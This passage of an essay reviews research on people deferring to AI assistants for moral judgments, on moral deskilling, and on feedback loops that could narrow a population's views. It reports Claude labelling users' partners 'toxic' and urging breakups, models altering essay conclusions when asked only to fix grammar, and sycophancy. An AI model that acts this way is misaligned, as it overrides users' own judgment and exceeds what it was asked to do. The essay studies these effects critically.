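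In the first experiment, 189 people judged six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell his uncle a laptop for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. Before judging, participants read four sentences of advice favouring either the selfish or the generous option. GPT-4o had written all of it, but some participants were told it came from Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy. They answered on a 100-point slider between the two options. Those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end. The stated source made no significant difference to this effect, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI.

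This doesn't quite show that the two advisers were equally persuasive. The study was small, so the effect of the advice could have differed between the labels by about 9 points in one direction or 13 in the other, which is about as large as the effect itself. But Krügel and colleagues, Ikeda, and Wolff also found little difference between AI and human advice, so the two advisers were probably about equally persuasive.

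The second experiment tested whether an adviser's record matters. Its 490 participants first judged either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car. They then questioned "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o instructed to give either useful or useless advice. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Finally, participants read advice on the original dilemma that appeared to come from AdviceAI, and judged the dilemma again. This advice was sensible, prewritten and the same for both versions.

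Answers changed by 18.5 points on average. That figure counts changes in either direction, so it includes people who moved against the advice and people who just placed the slider a little differently the second time. The researchers' statistical model implies these net shifts:

| AdviceAI's earlier answers | After generous advice | After selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 6 points more generous | 18 points more selfish |
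| Useless | 11 points more generous | 18 points more selfish |

People who had just seen AdviceAI recommend potted plants were therefore influenced at least as much as the others. They had noticed how bad it was, because after two questions they rated its quality 71 points lower than the other group did. The gap fell to 30 points after both groups read the sensible advice. The experiment was also large enough to make it unlikely that the useless version lost much influence. But the shifts are probably larger than usual, because Landes and colleagues chose these two dilemmas partly for how clearly the AI's advice had moved people in the first experiment.

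In the third experiment, AdviceAI recommended the selfish option to all 663 participants, but the accompanying text varied. Some read the original reasons, such as that the extra $100 could pay for future upgrades. Others read no reasons, just a neutral description of the dilemma that made the text equally long. The rest read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200.

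The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and adding good reasons had no significant further effect. The absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted this reversal and say it should be interpreted cautiously. They conclude that people defer to advice whenever it seems good enough, without appreciating its reasons or relying on the adviser's reputation. In a 2026 study, Krügel and colleagues also found that ChatGPT's advice on a life-and-death dilemma was as persuasive without a justification as with one.

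### Whether the results establish deference

These results make it unlikely that the AI's reasons caused most of the shift, but they don't rule out that the reasons caused some of it. The published averages imply a shift of about 10 points with good reasons and 7 without. Given the number of participants, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere between −1 and 7 points, so good reasons might have added nothing or doubled the effect.

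Another explanation involves no deference. Everyone given the laptop dilemma can see that $300 is more than $200 and that the seller has made a promise, and AdviceAI's remarks about upgrades add little to this. A bare recommendation may lead people to reconsider these facts and give the money more weight, or it may make them more comfortable admitting what they wanted to do anyway. In either case they would be acting on their own reasons, though not necessarily good ones.

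Researchers could run a better test by using a question where the important reason isn't obvious, and telling participants afterwards that a coin toss had decided which side the AI took. People who had deferred would then have no grounds for their new view, while people who had found the reasons convincing could keep it. Researchers could also give everyone a similar but new case, which people who had deferred would find harder if Hills is right.

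Even if participants deferred, they did so only partly. The average answer after a selfish recommendation, with or without good reasons, was still on the generous side of the scale. Landes and colleagues count it as deference when a person gives an adviser's word considerable weight. This is a looser standard than Hills's, which requires the person's judgment to rest purely on someone else's.

The result about AdviceAI's record is more secure and weakens the reply that appeals to reliability. Deferring gives people more correct views only if they defer less to worse advisers, and these participants showed no sign of doing so. They did check the advice for obvious nonsense. That check would catch advice that treats laptops as sentient, but it would not have helped Doreen, whose drafts were sensible and left her brother until last.

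### Moral skills that need practice

Deferring a little on one question may do no harm, but the philosopher Shannon Vallor worries about what happens when machines take over the activities in which people learn to be good. *Rituals and Machines* (2019) sets out her argument about moral deskilling, which goes roughly as follows:

1. People acquire moral skills as they acquire practical ones, through repeated practice and feedback.
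2. They get this practice in particular human activities, such as friendship, asking for help and caring for the sick.
3. Technology that changes or replaces these activities can leave people with fewer chances to practise, or with worse feedback.
4. Their moral skills may then weaken or never develop.
5. Good character depends on these skills, so it suffers too.

Vallor's example is robots that care for patients. A good nurse knows what a patient needs and how to provide it in a comforting way, which she can learn only from experience with patients. If robots do the caring, fewer people will learn how. Vallor doesn't oppose all such robots, because one that took over the most exhausting tasks could leave nurses with more energy for the rest.

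The argument also applies to assistants. To apologise to her sister, a woman normally has to work out what she did wrong, imagine how it felt and find the words. She then learns from her sister's response how well she has done. If an assistant writes the apology, she may skip most of this, and her sister will partly be responding to the assistant's writing. The ethicist Charles Ess expects a further stage, which he calls "no-skilling", in which people never get the chance to acquire such skills. On that view, teenagers who have always had an assistant to write their apologies would be worse off than their parents, who learned to write apologies before they stopped doing it themselves.

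The argument assumes that moral judgment needs this kind of practice. The *TWCF Project Description*, a research plan from the Australian National University, expects to defend this assumption on the grounds that judging well takes sensitivity to what matters in a situation, which people are unlikely to develop without experience. This would answer the objection that people could learn to judge well purely intellectually, in which case an assistant that discusses ethics at any hour would be an excellent teacher.

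The claim that assistants reduce practice is also open to doubt. Someone who would never have discussed a quarrel with anyone may get more practice by talking it through with an assistant. Zheng and colleagues concluded that religious people consult chatbots in addition to their other advisers. If so, those people may not be losing much human conversation. The effect on practice probably depends on what people ask the assistant to do.

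There is almost no direct evidence of moral deskilling. No published study appears to have measured people's moral skills before and after months of using an assistant. *Rituals and Machines* mentions a suggestion that children become rude when voice assistants obey them however they speak, but offers this as an illustration, not an established effect. Researchers could test the abilities Hills lists by randomly assigning people to use an assistant for personal decisions or to manage without one, then asking both groups to judge unfamiliar dilemmas unaided and explain their reasons.

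### Handing over moral judgments in real conversations

The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, gives some idea of how often people hand moral judgments to an assistant. Besides looking for judgments that had already become distorted, they rated each conversation for the potential for this to happen, which they define as users delegating moral judgments to the AI so that its values could override their own. Claude Opus 4.5 did the rating, after a smaller model had removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant. Anthropic published approximate rates for each level:

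| Potential for distorted value judgments | What the user does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for the AI's opinion but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly asks the AI to settle what is right or wrong | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |

These shares are small partly because so many people use Claude to write software. Sharma and colleagues reported that about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions, compared with less than 1 percent of conversations about software. If an assistant had 100 million conversations a day and the same rates applied, about 48,000 would fall in the severe category for value judgments and nearly half a million in the moderate one. But the researchers expect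 rates to vary between assistants because the models and their users differ.

In one group of conversations, people repeatedly asked whether they had been wrong in a romantic relationship or what they should do next. Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told them to leave, and some ended their relationships because of this. Across roughly 7,900 conversations with moderate or severe potential, users nearly always asked for the moral verdict themselves and rarely disputed it. Anthropic says people gave up their judgment voluntarily and Claude went along.

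The study's definitions produce some of that finding, because the researchers identified these conversations by looking for users who delegated moral judgment. The ratings are also fairly coarse. More than 95 percent were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so many mild cases could still have been confused with moderate ones, which are only a third as common. And because the researchers saw single conversations, they couldn't tell whether users who asked Claude for a verdict then asked other people too.

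Delegating a judgment doesn't necessarily distort it, and Sharma and colleagues say that deference isn't harmful in itself. They detected no distorted value judgments in their main sample. They seem to have found some in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, because they report that conversations with this distortion received fewer thumbs up than average. These conversations often included expressions of regret. In the same set, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise may mean that people were delegating more, or only that different people were leaving ratings.

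The study also includes some examples of the lost practice that concerns Vallor. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, some users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent them almost unchanged and came back for the next one. Others said they couldn't think for themselves. But people who already find such decisions hard have the most reason to ask for help, so these cases don't show that Claude weakened their abilities.

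Training on preferences may not stop models from substituting their judgment for the user's. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit this behavior, then used a standard preference model, which scores answers during training, to choose among Claude's replies. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not much change how often the behavior occurred.

Their standard for a good answer is also debatable. Conversations get the best rating when the AI helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives. On that scale, Peter would count as at risk because he takes women's word about sexism, even though doing so is sensible. An assistant that talked a user out of sincere contempt for foreigners might also get a poor rating, even if it moved her closer to the truth.

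### Assistants that advise or ask questions

Several philosophers think AI could make people better moral thinkers. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu propose a system that would tell a user what the moral principles she has chosen imply in her situation. It would use more information than she could and apply the principles more consistently.

A user might simply obey such an adviser, but could also learn from it. Lang quotes Giubilini and Savulescu's example of someone who asks for advice based on utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. He finds the advice so demanding that he adopts a milder view. This is an example of reflective equilibrium, because the advice reveals a conflict between his principle and his judgment, and he resolves it himself.

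Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers want the user to do more of the thinking. Their *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020) proposes an assistant that mainly asks questions, such as what the user means by a word, whether the facts support the user's view and whether the conclusion follows. Doreen argued that promises to the dead don't bind because there is nobody left to disappoint. A Socratic assistant could ask whether she would be free to break a promise to a living friend who would never find out. If she thinks not, disappointment can't be the only reason promises bind, and she has to look for another. That reason might not apply to her brother, but she will have practised applying a reason to a similar case, an ability Hills considers central to understanding.

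Lang doubts that a Socratic assistant could be neutral, because something has to determine which questions it asks. If the assistant began by asking what would happen to Doreen's niece without the nursing course, it would steer Doreen as much as the drafts did. She might even be more confident in her conclusion, because she would seem to have reached it herself. Questions give users more to do, but framing still influences them.

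Lang's own proposal is an adviser that learns the user's values. It would model both who the user is and who she wants to be, and give advice that brings the two closer together. The adviser would have to decide how to respond when she seems to change her mind, which Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. Suppose a woman who wanted to be a vegetarian starts eating meat and says she no longer cares about being one. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed her values, or she may be making excuses. Always accepting her latest view would mean accepting her excuses too, but holding her to her old values would prevent her from growing.

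The adviser faces the same problem of telling corruption from learning, but has to solve it during the conversation. Lang proposes that it reason with her. It would ask why her view had changed, and ask for a fuller explanation when the change was large, sudden and hard to account for. It wouldn't overrule her decisions, but it wouldn't update its picture of her until she had given some account of the change. Lang concedes that in the hardest cases a real change of values and an excuse may sound almost the same.

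The adviser might also have caused the user's change of mind. Lang recognizes that people tend to give machines more authority than they deserve, and suggests that personalized advisers should influence users as little as possible by default. He also thinks that many separate advisers would be safer than a single central one. Having many advisers helps less if most of them run on a few companies' models and share those models' leanings. The proposal is still theoretical, and an experiment would have to show whether users explain their changes of mind or just learn what to say to satisfy the adviser.

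### Evidence that assistants can help

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues had Americans rate moral advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

Good ratings don't show that advice is right, because people may be rating how much they like the conclusion. In the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, participants rated the quality of generous advice at 79 out of 100 on average and selfish advice at 39, although GPT-4o had written both to the same length. Still, few people can consult Appiah about a family quarrel. If the alternative is a tired friend or nobody, advice that readers find as thoughtful as his could be an improvement, especially when it raises something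 the person hadn't considered.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) offers evidence about how groups reason. It describes the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built to help small groups find common ground on divisive social and political questions. Each member writes down an opinion in private. The system drafts several group statements, predicts how each member would rank them and selects the one likely to have the widest support. The members then criticise that statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new one.

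The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the system's statements to ones written by human mediators 56 percent of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views often changed and moved closer together. The statements also incorporated the minority's criticisms while respecting the majority's position. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly drawn from a representative sample of people in the UK.

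This is better evidence for the optimists than the ratings of GPT-4o's advice, because the participants had to state and defend their own views. But a group can agree on a statement that is wrong, or reach agreement by dropping the hardest part of the question. The results also don't show why people changed their minds. They may have been persuaded by someone else's reasons, or they may have deferred to what looked like the group's position. Researchers also trained the system for this one task, so its success is weak evidence of what ordinary assistants do when someone asks for advice.

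### What separates help from replacement

Refusing to give verdicts wouldn't be enough to make an assistant helpful. The user who rejected utilitarianism learned something because his adviser told him plainly what it implied. Peter needs other people's verdicts. People in acute crisis may need to hear at once that they are in danger, and Sharma and colleagues accept that in such cases immediate safety should come before helping them find their own values.

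What the user contributes matters more. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people wrote out their opinions first and then criticised the system's drafts. In the second and third experiments by Landes and colleagues, people also answered before seeing any advice, but only by moving a slider, and even a bare recommendation then shifted their answers. This suggests that people need to commit to reasons as well as to an answer, though nobody has compared the two directly.

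The assistant also needs to give reasons that the user can check, including the best case against its recommendation. Reasons that only make an answer look respectable may get users into the habit of accepting whatever seems good enough. In an honest answer, the assistant could have told Doreen that the money would help her niece, that many people think a promise still binds after the person it was made to has died, and that the choice depends partly on what she thinks promises are for. She would then have known what she was deciding, even if she had still sold the boat.

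The most important difference appears only over time, in whether the user gets better at handling similar questions on her own. A driving instructor can get someone across town just as a taxi can, but also teaches her to drive. Most people are happy to take taxis for some journeys, and there is nothing wrong with asking an assistant to settle a small point of etiquette. But later reflection would suffer if people stopped learning to make the moral judgments it depends on.

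Users may not choose the assistant that teaches them more, given how well they rated the riskier conversations with Claude. Companies could look for signs of learning by following consenting users over many conversations, and Anthropic suggests studying the problem at the user level to develop better safeguards. The results would need careful interpretation, because someone who stops asking an assistant for moral advice may have learned to judge for herself, switched to another assistant or stopped wondering about the question.

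## How influence on individuals could narrow the moral views of a population

Doreen's change of mind could affect people she has never met. She might post on a forum for the bereaved that promises to the dead don't bind anyone, and a developer might train its next model on that post. If she gave the drafts a thumbs up, the developer might train on that rating too. The next model would then be very slightly more likely to put the dead last when it advises other people, some of whom will also write posts and rate drafts.

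*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes this loop, in which people's writing trains models, models influence people, and those people produce the next training data. Researchers have tested parts of it, such as whether people who use an assistant write more alike, but, according to the paper, nobody has studied the whole loop.

Developers choose and filter their data, and people also learn from sources other than assistants, which weakens the loop. But it may still favour whatever is already common. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Argument Collapse* that evaluators meant to reflect human preferences favoured common arguments over rarer ones, and AI-written essays over human ones. Training on such preferences would make common arguments even more common.

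### A model of how a population gets stuck

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) define lock-in as a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes dominant and persists while alternatives dwindle or vanish. They suspect that the feedback loop between people and AI systems leads to lock-in because each treats the other as an independent source. Their mathematical model shows how this could happen.

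In the model, one AI and N − 1 people all try to estimate the same unknown number. At every step each person takes a new measurement, which contains some random error. A person's own estimate is the average of her measurements so far, and her confidence in it, p, rises by a fixed amount with each one. She then hears the AI's estimate, which comes with a confidence of q, and combines the two:

combined belief = (p × own estimate + λ₂ × q × AI's estimate) / (p + λ₂ × q)

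The number λ₂ is her trust in the AI. At 0 she ignores it, at 1 she takes its stated confidence at face value, and above 1 she trusts it more than herself. Suppose her own estimate is 10 with a confidence of 2, and the AI's is 16 with a confidence of 8. If her trust is 0.5, the AI's estimate gets a weight of 0.5 × 8 = 4, so her new estimate is (20 + 64) / 6 = 14, with a confidence of 6. The AI updates in the same way on everybody's combined beliefs, weighting each person's confidence by λ₁.

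She mistakenly treats the AI's next report as new evidence, although it already includes her 14. She counts her own earlier opinion twice, the AI learns the result, and everyone becomes more confident, although no one has learned anything new.

This matters only if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1. The AI collects confidence from N − 1 people, discounted by λ₁, and passes it back to each of them, discounted by λ₂. If the product is above 1, confidence grows exponentially as it goes round the loop. Real measurements add only a fixed amount of confidence each time, so they soon count for almost nothing, and beliefs freeze at a value that is almost certainly false. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. (The theorem as printed refers to people's private averages, which always approach the truth, but its proof concerns the combined beliefs.) In numerical tests, every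 run with a product of 1.1 settled on a false value, and runs with 0.9 moved towards the true one.

Qiu and colleagues call the condition fairly weak. With 100 people and one AI, it is met if the people and the AI trust each other at levels only slightly above 0.1. With a million people, the threshold is about 0.001. But they add that trust tends to shrink as groups grow, since a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. This could stop the result from applying. If the AI treated all its users as one source, its trust in each user, λ₁, would be 1/(N − 1). The condition would then reduce to λ₂ > 1, meaning that people would have to trust the AI more than themselves.

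The model also counts a belief as "false" unless it is exactly right. If the AI relies mainly on many users whose early errors are unrelated, those errors mostly cancel out, and the population could freeze very close to the truth. It would freeze far from the truth if many people started out wrong in the same direction. The model therefore gives most reason to worry about moral blind spots that nearly everyone already shares.

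Applying the model to ethics requires the further assumption that there is something for people to get right, either moral facts or the conclusions that good reflection would reach. The closest moral equivalent of a measurement might be an experience such as nursing a dying parent, which can teach someone what children owe their parents. The model also assumes that people never talk to one another and never realise that the AI has been learning from them.

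### Simulated users and real ones

Qiu and colleagues then replaced the numbers with opinions in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with opinions taken from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue with them. The topics included whether population decline is good for the young. The model also played an expert who read all 100 opinions and announced a summary. The simulated people then revised their opinions according to how much the researchers had told them to trust the expert.

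Over 200 rounds, the simulated people's opinions on each of the four topics converged to about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, they had started in two camps with an average near the middle. Averaging alone would have brought them to the middle, so something else must have pushed them to one side, perhaps the model's own biases or the way it summarised. This shows that a shared adviser can do more than blend the views it receives. But it is weak evidence about real people, because one small model played every part and the simulated people never encountered new evidence.

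The researchers looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a public website over one year. They removed nearly 98,000 conversations that looked automated. Language models then listed the concepts in each conversation and picked out the 2.5 percent most closely related to morality, politics or religion. The researchers arranged all the concepts in a tree, with related ones on the same branch. Their main measure of diversity is based on the size of the smallest branch that contains two concepts picked at random from users' messages. Scores range from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for unrelated ones.

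Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The researchers also tested whether the trend bent downwards when the site switched to a new version of a model. On the main measure, it did at all three switches they could examine, though one of the other measures showed the opposite at one switch. They then followed the most active 1 percent of users, allowing for differences in language, date and length of conversation. Diversity appeared to fall after the switches in all six versions of this analysis, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

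Qiu and colleagues say this partially supports their hypothesis, but they don't know why the drops occurred. Other events around the same time could have changed what people asked about. Different people may have started using the site, though following the same users partly addresses this. People may also have moved some kinds of task from one model to the other, which the researchers suggest partly explains why the two trends differ.

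Even if the new versions caused the drops, that wouldn't establish a loop. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, and any of them could narrow what people ask about, even if the model had learned nothing from its users. To show a loop, researchers would have to vary how much a model learns from the people it advises. The measure also records topics, not opinions. It counts two people who ask about abortion from opposite sides the same way, and a population that agreed about everything could still score highly if it discussed many subjects.

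### Training models on moral change

An earlier project, *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), proposed a technical remedy called "progress alignment". Most training methods teach a model the values people hold now, including any blind spots. Progress alignment would instead teach models how moral views have improved over time, so that the models could help the process continue. The project's main example of moral improvement is the abolition of slavery.

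They gathered 38 gigabytes of books, laws, newspapers and other texts from 1221 to 2022 and used them to train 18 models, a smaller and a larger one for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. A set of 5,104 questions located each model's values on 19 dimensions. These models stand in for people of the past in three tests:

- In Follow, an AI has to keep up with values as they change from century to century.
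- In Predict, it has to anticipate where they will go next.
- In Coevolve, it also influences the simulated people, who train on its answers, and it scores well if their values end up close to those of later centuries.

Coevolve reproduces the loop on a small scale, and Tianyi Qiu, who led the project, later studied it in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. But the test rewards matching later views, which aren't always better, so an AI that perfectly predicted a wave of persecution would also score well. The texts are almost all in English, and for most of the period few people could publish. The researchers also built every historical model by retraining Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, so the thirteenth-century model probably reflects some modern views.

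*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses equations to study how values change. In its model, every person has a personal assistant that keeps a running estimate of her values. She gradually adapts as circumstances change, but talking with the assistant pulls her back towards its estimate. For someone with no social contacts, this pull multiplies her lag behind circumstances by 1 + α/λ, where α is the strength of the pull and λ is how fast the assistant updates its estimate. Both are 0.1 by default, so she lags twice as far behind as she would without the assistant.

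She may not notice, because in this model people keep using an assistant as long as it matches their values, even if the values of both no longer fit the world. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and sycophancy makes it harder to escape. Faster updating reduces the lag. However, they measure success by how well a person's values fit her surroundings, so an early opponent of slavery would have scored badly. They acknowledge that resisting society is sometimes morally necessary.

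### Why a small shared push matters

An assistant that moves each user only slightly may seem harmless. But errors that people share do more damage to a group's judgment than errors they make separately, because separate errors tend to cancel out. Statisticians express this as the effective number of independent opinions:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of people and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors. With a million people and a correlation of 0.01, the effective number is about 100. Adding more people hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

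Suppose a million people judge how wrong something is on a 100-point scale, and each is typically off by 10 points. If their errors are independent, the average of their answers will typically be off by about 0.01 points. Now suppose a shared assistant pushes everyone about 1 point in the same direction. This produces a correlation of about 0.01 between people's errors. Nobody would notice a change of 1 point in their own judgment, but the average is now off by about 1 point, a hundred times as much as before.

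The calculation assumes that there is a correct answer, that everyone's errors are about equally large, that the correlation between errors is the same for every pair of people, and that the group takes a simple average of its opinions. Because the correlation is between errors rather than opinions, people who agree because they have all seen the truth don't reduce the effective number.

It also assumes that people start out fully independent, which they never are. If a shared religion and shared newspapers had already produced a correlation of 0.05 between the opinions of a country's citizens, those opinions would count as only 20 independent ones, and adding another 0.01 would reduce this to about 17. Assistants could make a larger difference across countries, because people in different countries have had fewer influences in common.

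A group's average answer can become less accurate while each member's answer becomes more accurate. Tomašev and colleagues cite the diversity prediction theorem, which says that the squared error of a group's average answer equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their answers. If the truth is 10 and two people guess 6 and 14, each is off by 4 but their average is right. If an assistant then persuades both to say 8, each is off by only 2, but their average is now off by 2 as well.

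Moral inquiry involves persuasion as well as averaging. One person with a good argument can persuade everyone else, as early opponents of slavery eventually did. Variety matters here because somebody first has to notice the argument. If a shared assistant rarely mentions a consideration, anyone is less likely to notice an argument that depends on it, even if every user reasons well about the considerations the assistant does mention.

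### Whether people have become more alike

The best field evidence on what people write comes from Change.org, a petition website. In October 2023 it gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Users in Australia got the tool eleven weeks later. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) used this delay as a natural experiment in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. They measured how similar petitions were to one another using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Access to the tool raised average similarity by 0.056, or 23 percent, from a baseline of 0.240. It did not help petitions attract comments or signatures, although raters thought petitions from the period with the tool were better written.

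Petitions also became about 50% longer, and length can distort this kind of measure. In August 2026 Fengming Liu reported that conservatives on two Reddit forums had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release, while progressives had not. Three months later Liu withdrew the claim in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026). The similarity score Liu had used rises with comment length. Conservatives' comments had been getting shorter for years, and when that decline levelled off, the score appeared to show a sudden increase in similarity.

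Liu reanalysed all six million comments with a better embedding, comparing only comments of similar length. The apparent jump among conservatives shrank from 0.96 standard deviations to 0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero. Of the four groups in the study, only progressives who posted in the conservative forum showed a clear increase over the full period, and it was small. Left and right did come closer together, but this happened between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Liu also tested more than two thousand other dates, and ChatGPT's release date did not stand out. Testing other dates in WildChat the same way would show how unusual the drops at the version switches were.

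This problem affects the Change.org result less, because Australia provides a comparison and the researchers estimate that the AI wrote more than half of the petitions in countries with the tool. But petition length could still explain some of the 23 percent. The petitions could also have become more similar without the petitioners thinking more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* cites a study of 880,000 texts in which writing became more uniform but the core content stayed the same.

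An assistant can also change the opinion a text expresses without changing the writer's own. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and allowed 55 of them, chosen at random, to use GPT-4o mini. About half of the 55 relied on it heavily. These heavy users' essays resembled one another, and the share that took no side was 68.9 percent higher than among people who wrote alone. Heavy users felt their essays were less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. Participants chose how much to use the assistant, so heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

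A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids this problem. They had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. The models' revisions all moved the essays in the same direction, while the students' own revisions had moved them in many directions. Some models changed an essay's conclusion even when told to correct only the grammar. If developers later train a model on such essays, it will learn an opinion that no student held.

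Some evidence points towards more disagreement. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum. After ChatGPT's release, liberal users wrote more liberal comments and conservative users more conservative ones, though both became more polite. Comments that looked AI-assisted tended to echo the post they answered, which fits what researchers know about sycophancy. The change was concentrated among occasional users, who also showed more signs of using AI. Wang and colleagues could only estimate which comments involved AI, and Liu's experience is a reason to be cautious about any comparison of the periods before and after ChatGPT's release.

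These studies concern politics and everyday causes more than ethics. The closest to moral discussion is *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025), in which 217 students discussed in groups of three whether a self-driving car should protect its passengers, protect pedestrians or treat all lives equally. In some groups, the third member was secretly GPT-5. Students gave better-grounded arguments, centred on care and fairness, when GPT-5 was supportive, and drew on a slightly wider range of values when it was contrarian. In every condition, students' final choices depended mainly on their initial views.

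This result is what we would expect if assistants narrow people's reasons more than their verdicts, as in the case of Ruth and Miriam. But it comes from one short discussion, and the students didn't know they were talking to an AI. No published study appears to have tracked whether a population's moral reasons have become more alike since assistants became common, so the evidence is still indirect. What people publish with an assistant's help has become more similar in some places, but we don't know whether they also think more alike.

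### What could keep views varied

Competition between companies should help, especially if their assistants' errors are unrelated. If ten such assistants shared the million users equally, the effective number of opinions would rise from about 100 to about 1,000. But the errors seem to be related. Kim and colleagues compared essays from five companies' models with human contributions to 195 *New York Times* debates. Within a debate, 65.3 percent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'.

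Assigning assistants different roles may do more to keep ideas varied than relying on different brands. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had people write essays either alone, with one general assistant, or with two assistants in different roles. Both kinds of help improved the essays, but people with two assistants produced a wider range of ideas than people with one.

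Personalization could also preserve variety, since an assistant that learns each user's values has less reason to give everyone the same advice. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writing style formally, and in its model the choice between a shared and a personalized assistant helps determine whether writers converge on one norm or each settle into their own. Qiu and colleagues object that personalization only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. By their own condition, however, the small ones are harder to create, because with one person and one AI the product of the two trust levels must exceed 1, so at least one of them has to trust the other more than itself. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, people with personal assistants may stay different from one another but each change more slowly. Slower change is probably less harmful to later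 reflection than uniformity, since somebody in a varied population is more likely to hold the view that others need to hear.

Many users also resist this influence. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study, 12 of the 55 people with access to the assistant refused to let it write any of their essay. The essays of people who used it lightly were about as varied as those of people who wrote alone. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) describes an experiment in which people debated a chatbot that disagreed with them. Their opinions changed only 0.12 points more than those of people who just read fixed statements, a difference that could easily be chance, while the chatbot's stated position changed 1.2 points more. If half the million people were unaffected by the shared push, the effective number would rise from 100 to about 400. Some of that half would still pick up the assistant's views from friends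 who used it, so the true figure would be lower.

Finally, agreement is sometimes a sign of moral progress. Opinion about slavery varies far less than it did in 1750, and nobody should want the old variety back. Measuring how similar people's views are can't distinguish this from everyone making the same mistake, so it is more informative to look at how they came to agree. Abolitionists included Quakers who appealed to the equality of souls, economists who thought forced labour wasteful, and people who had been enslaved and described what it was like. When people reach the same conclusion from such different starting points, their agreement is evidence for it. If a billion people agreed because similar assistants had given them all the same three reasons, their number would add very little evidence that they were right.

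## How changed views would reach later reflection, and whether it could repair them

Agreement of that kind could still matter later, because some methods for working out what humanity wants act on the wishes most people share. Changed views could affect the judgments that later reflection starts from, the standard people use to accept or reject arguments, or people's willingness to reflect at all.

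### The judgments reflection starts from

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the best-known method of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would want if he knew where the diamond was, which is box B.

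In Yudkowsky's provisional proposal, a powerful AI would use detailed models of everyone's minds to work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. It would act where those wishes agreed. Strong and settled wishes would count for more than weak or confused ones, so a firm preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a vague one held by 60 percent. The AI would need more agreement to bring about a particular future than to prevent one. Where people's development could go several ways, it would leave the options open.

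The method has some protection against bad influences. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he wants to because Steve hurts people. The AI examines the history of Fred's mind and finds that he decided out of hatred and made up the reason afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if the hatred faded. The AI therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

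Doreen's case is harder than Fred's. The AI could discover that her assistant's drafts kept putting her dead brother last, and that she then stopped believing in promises to the dead. But she shrugged when she heard about the drafts, whereas Fred already rejects hatred as a reason. If she would still shrug after knowing more and thinking longer, the AI would still count her new view. If millions of people came to share it through similar assistants, their agreement would give it more weight, even though it came from one source. The AI could correct for this only if people's extrapolated selves wanted it to, because Yudkowsky lets people's own wishes determine which of their desires count.

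### The standard for judging arguments

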